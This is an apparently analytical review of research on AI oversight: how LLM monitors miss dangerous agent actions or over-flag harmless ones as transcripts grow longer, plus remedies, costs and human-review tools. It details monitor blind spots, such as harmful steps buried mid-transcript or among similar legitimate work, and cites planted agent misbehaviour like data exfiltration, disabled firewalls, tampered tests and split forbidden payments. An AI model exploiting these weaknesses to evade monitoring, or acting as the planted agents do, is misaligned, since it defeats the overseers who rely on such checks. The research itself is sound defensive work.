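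LEAD uses disagreement among a model's replies to find the hard moves, so it often misses mistakes that the model makes almost every time. With 13 checkers, the program collects 13 replies. If a model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the chance that all 13 replies contain it is about 0.1%, so the program almost always looks ahead and can correct the mistake. If the model makes the mistake 95% of the time, that chance is 51%, so the program accepts the wrong move without looking ahead about half the time.

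Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest using several models together. This should reduce the false agreement, though they did not test it. They also found that splitting a task into the smallest possible steps is not always best. On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make as many moves as it liked in each call than when it had to make one at a time. If the first move in a call was right, the later ones tended to be right too.

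If a model mistakes a certain faulty encryption routine for a safe one, ten copies of it will probably make the same mistake. A company that relies on repeated reviews might then take the ten matching verdicts as strong evidence that the routine is safe.

### Working with and without tools

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues more directly for a built-in limit. In its main test, a model must find a sequence of allowed operations that turns a scrambled arrangement into a target arrangement. The paper measures difficulty by depth, the smallest number of operations needed. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Across 12 models, accuracy without tools dropped below 50% between depths 19 and 31. On the same test, models scored 76% to 94% with tools, compared with 17% to 42% without.

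Guo and colleagues think that errors become more frequent as a model's working gets longer, because it becomes harder for the model to pick out the current state from everything it has written. In their formula, the error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the starting error rate and γ/L is the amount that each further step adds. The chance of reaching step m without an error is then at most

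exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

Guo and colleagues estimate that each step adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. With a starting error rate of 2%, the formula gives an accuracy of 77% at depth 10, 50% at depth 22 and 34% at depth 30, which closely matches GPT-4o's results. A constant error rate that also gave 50% at depth 22 would give 73% at depth 10 and 39% at depth 30. The rising rate fits better, but they acknowledge that it makes only a modest difference over this range.

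They argue that the limit lies in the architecture, partly because further training on solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points and encouraging longer answers raised it by only 0.8. These results are evidence against some easy fixes, but much weaker evidence that no training would work. Their theory also has gaps. Their upper bound on how much a model can keep track of is far higher than these puzzles require, so it cannot explain the failures. The spreading of attention that they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they attribute the rest to an effect they did not measure separately.

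The puzzles also require a search. At greater depths a model has to carry out more operations and choose from vastly more sequences, and either could cause a failure at depth 30. A search program solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second, so giving the model tools removes both difficulties. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps in the running-sum test, so a depth of 19 to 31 can't be a general limit on the number of steps a model can track, though it may be a fair estimate for this kind of puzzle and these models.

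Tools help more on some tasks than on others. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models trained to store their working in an outside memory and look it up. They could handle logic problems with 1,000 linked parts, far larger than those in their training. The same method extended their range much less on the Tower of Hanoi. The paper notes that this puzzle, unlike the other tasks, needs an answer whose length grows exponentially as disks are added.

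Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with one exactly correct state at every step. They make no prediction about summarising or about reasoning where an approximate answer is enough. An agent's review of a codebase includes both kinds of work. A program can keep an exact list of the files checked, but judging whether a change is dangerous doesn't involve an exact state that a program could track. The gains from tools in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much tools would help with that judgement.

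### From puzzle moves to working hours

Agents do most long tasks with tools and can test their work as they go, so measurements on realistic tasks matter more for oversight than puzzle scores do. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, with no apparent fixed limit. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months.

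METR bases its time horizons on people who are skilled but new to the project, so a 27-hour horizon corresponds to what a new contractor could do in that time. Someone who knew the code well might need much less. On tasks close to its own time horizon, where the overall success rate is about 50%, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group, just as adding votes doesn't correct a Checker Jumping move that a model keeps getting wrong.

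Supervision usually has to succeed far more often than half the time. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. As an illustration, the half-life model gives one if the chance of failure per minute is constant:

27 hours × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ 23 minutes.

Ord now favours an alternative curve, in which the risk of failure at each moment falls as a task goes on. This curve gives much shorter time horizons at high success rates.

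| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (Weibull curve, k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The 23-minute estimate may be too high. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would predict 44 minutes at 80%, while the falling hazard would predict 21 minutes, which is closer to the measured result. If the constant-hazard ratio held and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take about 22 months to reach 27 hours. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, so the failure point should also keep moving for work that requires high reliability, though from a much lower starting level.

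ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the horizons with the uncertainty in human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

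In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The converted figure of 23 minutes is also harder to interpret, because it falls in the range where length is a poor guide to difficulty. A company that cut its review tasks from 30 minutes to three might gain less reliability than it hoped.

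METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It treats searching a huge text for one detail the same way, because many people or models could share the work. By that standard, checking 5,000 files for exposed passwords is a short task repeated many times. Working out how a flaw spreads between those files is a long task, because each discovery changes what the reviewer should look at next. The time horizon is more informative about tracing the flaw, while dividing the work into small calls is more useful for finding the passwords.

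### Results on everyday work

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found that agents do worse on messier ones. Figures from OpenAI suggest that the difference is large. When its staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents complete 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete a three-hour task about 93% of the time under a constant hazard, and about 83% under the falling one. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differ, and staff may delegate some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, these factors would have to have a large effect to explain a gap of around 40 percentage points.

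Agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in the same OpenAI data, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. Checking a training run is a form of supervision, so the first figure is moderately encouraging, although about one check in five went wrong.

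In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the company data with forecasts based on METR's measurements. He estimates that, at 80% success, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios depend on his method, because he derived the forecasts from a general index of model ability, not from METR's results for the same models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a simpler test by researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. They gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from the researchers' own jobs, and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

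### When a program can check the work

Task length matters much less when a program can reject mistakes as they occur. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of its agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. The proof is far longer than any chain of reasoning a model could be trusted to complete unaided. But a program checks that every inference follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an agent can fail at a step many times without any of the failures ending up in the finished proof.

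If an agent gets a step right with probability p and a checker rejects every wrong attempt, the agent needs 1/p attempts per step on average, because it only has to produce the right answer once. At 40% accuracy, that is 2.5 attempts per step, whether the task has ten steps or a million. If the agent instead voted on the same step until one answer led by three votes, and all the wrong answers agreed, it would choose the wrong one 77% of the time.

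This arithmetic covers execution but not planning. An agent can write a series of valid steps that lead nowhere, and a checker will accept each one. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what the researchers intended. That is manageable for a famous theorem, which is short and can be read by many mathematicians. It is much harder for an instruction like "make sure this software is safe". Agents can run a test suite after every change, but the tests cover only what their writers thought of, and an agent may be able to change the tests.

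Checkers also matter during training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can score the answers. This training method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Models may therefore improve most slowly on tasks that a program can't check.

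METR's update included some tasks of that kind. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They also designed new tests of AI systems, which is itself oversight work, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful.

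## How monitors perform as transcripts get longer

The models in the puzzle studies had to write long answers, whereas a monitor reads a long transcript and writes a short verdict, so failure at the first task may not carry over to the second. Three studies from 2026 tested monitors directly, and in each, at least some monitors got worse as transcripts grew. The declines differ considerably in shape, and the puzzle results would have predicted only part of them.

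### Dangerous actions in long coding sessions

Transcripts of coding agents often run past 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000. For *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger built longer ones by joining harmless coding sessions to transcripts from MonitorBench, a test set in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous, such as disabling a firewall. They placed the harmless sessions either before the dangerous part or on both sides of it. They also made an easier test by adding an obviously harmful command to one step of a clean transcript. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it.

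The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each read the whole transcript and had to begin its reply with "true" or "false". The instructions were similar to those Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact, and Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure the false-alarm rates more precisely, so the results are better for comparing one model at different lengths than for ranking the three.

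After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as they did in the original transcripts. These ratios don't show the actual miss rates. Because a miss rate can't exceed 100%, a monitor whose misses rose 30-fold can have missed at most about 3% of the actions in short transcripts. A monitor whose misses only doubled could have missed up to 50% of them, and might be worse at both lengths.

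Monitors also had the most trouble spotting dangerous actions in the middle of a transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a model without thinking caught only 5% of the dangerous actions. Flagging transcripts at random with a 2% false-alarm rate would catch 2%. The detection rate fell much less for Opus 4.6 with thinking, but none of the three models caught all of the obvious commands in long transcripts.

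More thinking usually helped, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger thinking budget when all the harmless material came first, and Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget. Thinking may have made such a difference partly because of the answer format. A model that has no thinking tokens and must begin with "true" or "false" has to reach its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. In the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps under that restriction.

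Each dangerous action took up only a short stretch of the transcript, so the study doesn't show how well monitors detect harm that builds up over many steps. The long transcripts were also somewhat artificial because they joined unrelated sessions, which might make a dangerous step easier or harder to spot than in a real transcript.

### Suspicion scores that stop telling records apart

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) found problems at much shorter lengths. The agent they tested had to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed each of her friends, and pay them. The researchers lengthened records of this task to more than 50,000 tokens by inserting extra email and file searches. They then planted a wrong payment at the beginning, middle or end, making 20 records for each combination of length and position. They paired each harmful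 record with a harmless one that differed only in the planted part.

Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, gave each record a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues measured how well a monitor separated the two kinds by its suspicion gap:

Δ = mean score for harmful records − mean score for harmless records.

If a monitor gives harmful records an average score of 4.5 and harmless ones an average of 1.5, the gap is 3. If it gives every record a 4, the gap is zero, and a rule that flags any score above 3 would flag every record.

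Beyond about 30,000 tokens, monitors could rate the harmless records as more suspicious than the harmful ones. In records of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the two kinds almost equally suspicious. Yang and colleagues call this paranoia, and suggest that a model defaults to high suspicion when it can't keep track of events. Martin and Roger saw the opposite problem, with monitors letting harmful actions through. The difference may be partly because Martin and Roger tuned their instructions to keep false alarms low.

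Length does not explain all of the poor scores. The gap shrank most for payments to an email address with one letter changed and for forbidden large payments that the agent split into smaller ones. Sonnet 4.5 was bad at recognising the other two kinds of wrong payment at every length. In those, the agent paid someone other than the person named in a file or spent money from the wrong budget category. The instructions may have contributed, because they included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious." This gives a monitor some reason to excuse a payment that breaks a spending rule.

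The longer records also differed from the shorter ones in content. In the misspelt-address records, inserted material made up about 10% of the tokens at lengths of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and 47% in the next length band, where the problems began. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap also collapsed in the split-payment records, where the inserted share never exceeded about 10%.

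### Seven monitors on one task

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked monitors to decide whether an AI service had given one customer's data to another. The reply alone isn't enough to decide this. If the service tells a customer that her delivery address is 14 Elm Street, the reply looks the same whether the address is hers or a stranger's. Xu therefore ran each request twice, changing the other customer's data in between, and showed the monitor the records of both runs. Xu instructed the monitor to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs, because that meant the reply depended on someone else's data.

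Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean replies they approved. Guessing would score 50%. Seven models averaged 90.0% on two-line exchanges and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions in which the value was stated halfway through.

When Xu varied transcript length from 2 to 64 turns, the monitors' average score declined smoothly, but no single monitor followed that pattern. Five of the seven held steady or improved by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from near-perfect to barely better than chance. Their scores on short sessions would not have identified them beforehand.

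The models tested were older, the sessions were synthetic, and replies were limited to 40 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. Today's reasoning models might all perform steadily as transcripts get longer. Anyone choosing a monitor would still need to test that particular model on full-length transcripts, since an average over several models could hide a failure in the one they use.

Xu also works out how well any monitor could do. Let P₀ be the distribution of records from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from leaking ones. Then

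balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Xu constructed the single records so that TV was 0, which made 50% the best possible score. Shown only one record, the monitors averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. On a graph, that flat line could pass for a monitor that copes well with long transcripts, when in fact it had no accuracy to lose.

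### Decline and collapse

When a puzzle-solving model collapses, its score falls to zero. A monitor's accuracy doesn't fall that far, because a monitor that can no longer follow the transcript still gives verdicts, and some of them are right by luck. The nearest equivalent to collapse is when a monitor flags harmful transcripts no more often than harmless ones. By that standard, Sonnet 4.5 came close to collapse in the payments test, as did two of Xu's seven monitors and the model without thinking that caught 5% of dangerous actions. Opus 4.6 with thinking got worse but didn't collapse, and Xu's other five monitors didn't get worse at all.

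Agents that check code also seem to get worse gradually. *WitnessGym* (2026) had coding agents confirm a known type of bug by writing a test that exposes it. It grouped 400 cases by the length of the execution context, roughly the chain of program activity the agent must reconstruct to trigger the bug. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of the cases with short contexts and 52% of those with long ones. OpenHands, an agent system running the open model Devstral 2, fell from 44% to 20%. With 100 cases per group, drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

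Martin and Roger mainly compare the original transcripts with ones that have 800,000 tokens added. Comparing two lengths can't show whether performance declines steadily or drops suddenly somewhere between them. This matters to a company that has tested its monitor at 100,000 tokens and wants to use it at 300,000, because the test gives some idea of what to expect if the decline is steady but may give none if there is a sudden drop.

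### Reading a long input and writing a long output

Martin and Roger found that monitors become less likely to notice a harmful action as the number of harmless actions around it grows. The p^n rule for compounding errors doesn't explain this weakness, because it applies to steps that a model carries out in sequence, and a monitor that reads a transcript once gives a single verdict. If the monitor judged every action separately, it would be as likely to notice one harmful action among 2,000 harmless ones as among 20. Self-conditioning doesn't explain it either, since a monitor giving its first verdict has no earlier verdicts of its own to imitate.

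Researchers call the decline in model performance on longer inputs context rot. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) kept their tasks simple and varied only the length of the input. Performance still fell as inputs grew, often unevenly. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) examined input and output length separately by having models identify a player's strategy from a record of 100 to 1,000 rounds of play. Accuracy fell in every model as the record got longer, even though a longer record contains more evidence. The relation between accuracy and the length of a model's own output varied between models.

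Agents seem to have a different problem. When *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) limited how much text agents had in their context, they did worse, which suggests that their decline came from the number of steps rather than the length of the input. *ProgramDistill* (2026) supports the same explanation. Its agents scored lower when a program needed more repairs that depended on each other, even among runs with similar amounts of text in context. A model that does well as a long-running agent may therefore still be a poor monitor of long transcripts, and vice versa.

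The kind of text around a harmful action may matter more than the amount. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), models looked up the value for a given key in inputs of 512 to 32,000 tokens. The rest of the input was either neutral material or statements in the same format as the correct one. At equal lengths, the loss of accuracy depended on the kind of surrounding text. Statements that gave the same key a different value did the most damage, and a single one multiplied the loss of accuracy by 9 to 110 times.

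If monitoring works the same way, a test that an agent has tampered with is harder to find among legitimate changes to tests than among the same number of tokens of unrelated web searches. This is plausible, but looking up a value is much simpler than judging an action, and 32,000 tokens is a short transcript. Researchers could easily check this by padding the same harmful transcript with similar work in one condition and dissimilar work in another.

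The puzzle results are a better guide when a monitor has to track state. A monitor can recognize that a command sending a user's files to a stranger is wrong without any context, but it can only tell that a payment to Olivia is wrong if it remembers that a file read much earlier named Jake as the person to pay. Catching the wrong payment is more like checking move 700 in a list of Tower of Hanoi moves, and Sonnet 4.5 did it badly even in short records.

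Monitors may also stop early, as the puzzle models did. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that long contexts lead search agents to give premature, uncertain answers, and when Opus 4.6 acted as a monitor, it didn't use its extra thinking budget. But none of the three monitor studies established that monitors skip parts of a transcript.

Scores on long-context retrieval tests are not a safe substitute for testing a monitor. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, named Opus 4.6 as the only model that stayed highly reliable at finding information in a million tokens. Yet it was one of the three models that missed at least twice as many dangerous actions in Martin and Roger's long transcripts. Retrieval tests usually specify what to find, but a monitor has to recognise something harmful without knowing what form it will take.

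### Reminders, specific questions and training

The remedy that takes the least compute is to repeat the instructions. Martin and Roger noticed that models could identify an obvious harmful command if the transcript ended immediately after it, so they inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions after every tool call. This helped with the obvious commands, but not with the subtler MonitorBench actions when 300,000 harmless tokens stood on each side. Reminders are worth trying, since a 50-token reminder after each of 500 actions adds only 25,000 tokens, but they seem to work mainly on actions that the model would recognise anyway if it were attending to the right part of the transcript.

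A more specific instruction can help more. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. Seven monitors averaged 58.9%, which rose to 83.8% after Xu added a rule to check whether the value was of the right type for the field. A 20-line program scored 100%. The rule made no difference when the leaked value was of the right type, because a single record then contained no evidence of the leak. Specific instructions therefore help most with failures that somebody has thought of beforehand, and for some of those an ordinary program is better.

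Training has helped less so far. Martin and Roger fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1, on transcripts of about 65,000 tokens with harmful one-line commands planted in them. The model got much better at finding similar commands but showed no clear improvement on MonitorBench. They also trained it on artificial records, including a log of company spending with rules about who needed approval. This helped slightly with the planted commands but made the model worse on MonitorBench. They think better training data could still improve monitors, but they had not found any that did.

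### The cost of checking more often

A monitor can also read the transcript while the agent is still working. Each new action then comes at the end of what the monitor reads rather than in the middle. Martin and Roger found that checking more often improved detection. But frequent checks require the monitor to reread the earlier part of the transcript many times.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and the monitor rereads everything after each one. It reads 1,000 tokens the first time, 2,000 the second, and 500,000 the last, so the total is

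1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 1,000 × (500 × 501)/2 = 125,250,000 tokens.

Reading the finished transcript once would take 500,000 tokens. If a session has n actions of L tokens each, and the monitor rereads the whole transcript so far after every m actions, it reads Ln(n + m)/(2m) tokens in total. Doubling the length of the session roughly quadruples the number of tokens read when checks are frequent, but only doubles it for a single reading at the end.

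*The million token models* lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens in spring 2026, regardless of input length. At that price, the options compare as follows.

| When the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 0.5 million | $2.50 |
| Every 50 actions | 2.75 million | $14 |
| Every 10 actions | 12.75 million | $64 |
| Every 4 actions | 31.5 million | $158 |
| Every action | 125.25 million | $626 |
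| Every action, but only that action and the 20 before it | 10.3 million | $51 |

Some models cost more on long inputs. The software developer Simon Willison noted in March 2026 that OpenAI charged a higher rate for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens. But much of the computation in rereading a transcript is repeated, and a system could store the results instead. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the agent's own network and examines its internal state. When it runs as a separate process, it has to reread the conversation at every check, which takes more computation as the conversation grows. If developers built it into the agent's system, it could reuse the agent's results, and each check would need only one very small extra calculation.

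Checking a sample of the steps is the simplest way to save money. In one of its two test settings, *Telling FIBS* (2026) had its text-reading monitors score every fourth step of each episode plus the last step, which came to 26% to 28% of the steps. Some commercial models refused to score certain steps, or their provider blocked the request, a problem the table leaves out. A company has to decide how to treat a refusal. *Telling FIBS* counted it as the highest suspicion score for some monitors, which is cautious but could add false alarms.

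Frequent checks help more with where a dangerous action sits in the transcript than with the transcript's length. In Martin and Roger's test, the dangerous part was already at the end, but monitors still missed it more often when 800,000 tokens came before it. Showing the monitor only the last 21 actions would also keep its input short, and would cost less than a tenth as much as rereading everything, but it would hide any earlier instruction that makes the latest action wrong. How much that matters is uncertain, because Arike, Moreno and colleagues found that monitors often did better with less information about the agent's reasoning and actions (*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*).

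More verdicts also mean more chances of a false alarm. If 500 verdicts were independent, each would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 25,000 to keep the rate for the whole transcript at 2%. Verdicts on nearly identical text will tend to agree, so the requirement is probably less strict. Even so, a monitor tuned to a 2% rate on whole transcripts would need retuning before it could run after every action.

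Another way to cut the cost is to screen everything with a cheap classifier and send only suspicious cases to a full model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and cost far less. It also describes training probes on long inputs as a difficult engineering problem, and introduces a new probe design partly to address it.

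*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that probes trained on short inputs fail badly on long ones. It also describes a two-stage system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second check. The system uses a fortieth of the computation of the classifier it replaced. Such systems look for misuse by a model's users, so their results may not apply to agents' transcripts. But they show that the risk in any two-stage design lies in the first check, because anything it misses will never reach the second.

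### Extracting the facts before judging them

Yang and colleagues split the monitor's job between two calls to a model. The first call reads the whole record and writes a ledger, a short list of relevant facts such as who was supposed to get money and who got it. They instruct it to collect information and don't mention suspicion. The second call receives only the ledger, so it never has to process a long input. It compares the ledger with the safety rules and gives a score from 1 to 5.

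With fact extraction, Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of wrong payment, even in records of more than 50,000 tokens. All seven models improved at spotting payments from the wrong budget category. The method also reduced refusals. Haiku 4.5 had refused to give a verdict on an agent splitting up a forbidden payment in every record below 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. It complied when asked only to extract facts from a log.

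Neutral wording also had a disadvantage, because some ledgers described split payments so matter-of-factly that the second call failed to classify the pattern as harmful and gave it a low score. Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, improved little on the harder kinds of payment even with a ledger.

The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat. Yang and colleagues gave the ledger monitor separate extraction instructions for each of the four kinds of wrong payment, while the ordinary monitor had one general prompt about concerning behaviour. The instructions specified which facts to look for, and Xu's results show how much such a hint can help by itself. A fairer test would give the ordinary monitor the same list of facts to check. A company that wanted ledgers for 20 kinds of harm might have to pay for 20 readings of each transcript, or ask for one ledger that covers them all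 and risk leaving something out. The second call cannot recover any fact that the first omits.

Some evidence for the general idea comes from a different setting. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on harmful work spread across several changes to a codebase. Monitors that only saw more of the raw history still missed much of the harmful work. Adding a monitor that kept a running record of links between suspicious changes lowered the combined system's miss rate from 93% to 47%. That is a large improvement, but the system still misses too much to be relied on alone.

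### Two hundred false alarms

If harmful sessions are very rare, most of the sessions a monitor flags will be harmless, even with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions and ten of them contain a harmful action. The monitor flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless sessions, or about 200. If its miss rate is 20%, it also flags eight of the harmful ones. Reviewers then have about 208 sessions to check, and only about one in 26 contains a harmful action.

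If longer sessions raise the miss rate to 60%, the monitor catches four harmful sessions instead of eight, and the reviewers' queue shrinks from 208 to 204. Nobody would notice such a small drop in flags, so to detect the higher miss rate, the company would need to plant harmful actions or have people read some of the sessions the monitor passed.

Reviewing 200 false alarms could take 5,000 hours if each transcript is 500,000 tokens long. That is roughly 375,000 words, or about 25 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A monitor that flags the specific suspicious step would save most of that time, provided that reviewers can judge the step without reading the rest of the session. Halving the false-alarm rate would also eliminate 100 of the reviews, but it usually means more misses.

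### Transect and the human reviewer

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, October 2026) describes a free software package that AISI built for human reviewers, which turns a long transcript into a timeline. Some of the timeline comes directly from the log, without using a model, including how many tokens each stage used, when a person messaged the agent, and when the agent handed work to sub-agents. Language models produce other parts by sorting the agent's outputs into categories that the user has defined. Each label links to the passage it describes, so a reviewer can check it against the original.

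They tried it on a session in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The session ran to almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it. The timeline showed a long opening stretch spent mostly on permissions and tools, then building and testing, and finally repeated rounds of writing and reviewing the manuscript.

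To produce the labels, Opus 4.7 classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, with up to three outputs on either side for context, so no single judgment needed a long input. One set of labels took 2,900 calls, and a model given at most seven outputs at a time may miss connections between distant ones. Transect's timeline lets reviewers look for some of those connections themselves. Users can also add their own scanners. One written by Pilditch and colleagues found 922 cases in which one agent session had read a file that another had written earlier, but it could not determine the purpose of the reading in 558 of them.

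All five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs, and the timeline marks where they differed. Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement does not make a label correct. Checking the labels would require people to classify some of the outputs independently.

Only two of the 580 outputs had the label for forming hypotheses. The agent may have rarely formed them, or it may have done so during other work, which a single label per output would hide. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that a behaviour was absent. Similarly, a timeline without any "harmful" labels would give a safety reviewer only weak evidence that the agent did nothing harmful.

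The case study covers one session, and its purpose was to understand how the agent did research, not to find harmful actions. Pilditch and colleagues did not test whether reviewers catch more harmful actions with Transect than without it. To find out, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same long transcripts containing known harmful actions, let only one group use the timeline, and compare the groups' miss rates, false alarms and reading times.

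## How monitors perform as the work they check gets harder

A monitor can fail on hard work even when the transcript is short, since a ten-line proof may contain a mistake that only an expert would spot. If a model that cannot solve a task also cannot tell whether another model has solved it, the puzzle results would imply that monitors fail as tasks get harder. The usual reason to expect monitors to do better is that checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one.

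### Why a monitor might outlast a solver

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. To solve a task, a model has to find a correct answer among many wrong ones.
2. To check an answer, a model only has to decide whether that one answer is correct.
3. Deciding takes less work than finding, and the difference grows as tasks get harder.
4. Models fail when a task demands more work than they can do reliably.
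5. A monitor can therefore judge work that is too hard for the same model to produce.

A company whose monitor is about as capable as its agents is relying on the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. That claim is the weak point in the case for such a monitor. Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim for a class of problems called NP, whose correct answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most of them believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. An agent's finished work rarely comes with such evidence, so whether checking is easier depends on the work.

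Factoring is the clearest case in favour of the argument that checking is easier than solving. To find the factors of 8,051 by hand, someone might try every prime number up to 83, which takes 23 divisions, but checking a model's claim that it is 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. For a 600-digit number with two 300-digit factors, the check takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second, while finding the factors is impractical with any published method on existing computers. The check is easy because a program can do it. A language model that worked through the multiplication without running a program, at 99.99% accuracy per step, would have about a one in 8,000 chance of completing 90,000 steps without a mistake.

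Checking a 255-move solution to eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes almost as much work as writing it. A solver that knows the standard method hardly has to choose its moves, and the checker still has to track the disks through the whole list. At 99% accuracy per step, each has about an 8% chance of reaching the end without losing its place. A solver that loses its place writes an illegal move, whereas a checker that loses its place will often mistake a legal move for an illegal one and raise a false alarm. A short program can replay the list perfectly, so a monitor with tools should run one.

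The solver can also make the check easier by writing out the full position after every move. The checker then only has to compare each position with the one before it, and a company could divide the 255 comparisons among separate calls. Agents could keep similar records, such as a list of the permissions in force after each step, but the monitor would need to compare these records with the actual tool results.

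A research report may be flawed because the agent left out an experiment. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raised a model's test score from 71% to 76%. The new method used twice as much computing time, and the agent never trained a model for that long with the old method, so nobody can tell whether the method or the extra time made the difference. Every sentence in the report may be true, so to object, the checker has to think of the missing experiment, which takes much of the knowledge needed to design the study.

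Xu found a fault of this kind in an early version of the test where monitors look for leaked customer data. Xu had written the pairs of customer values by hand, and two leading models certified all 40 sets as sound. A simple statistical test then showed that the other customer's value was larger or later in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. A monitor could have done well just by flagging large values. The design lacked random assignment, and after Xu added it, three of the original findings no longer held. This is only one incident, but nobody planted the fault, and each pair looked reasonable on its own.

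### Finding the first mistake

Most studies of models as checkers use mathematics, where people can largely agree on what counts as a mistake. In the usual set-up, which *FaithSieve* (2026) describes, the checker receives a problem and a solution in numbered steps, and it must either approve the solution or name the earliest step that makes it unreliable. Binary accuracy measures only whether the checker tells sound solutions from flawed ones, while exact accuracy also requires it to name the right step. Exact accuracy is useful because a checker that rejects everything will be right about every flawed solution without finding any flaws.

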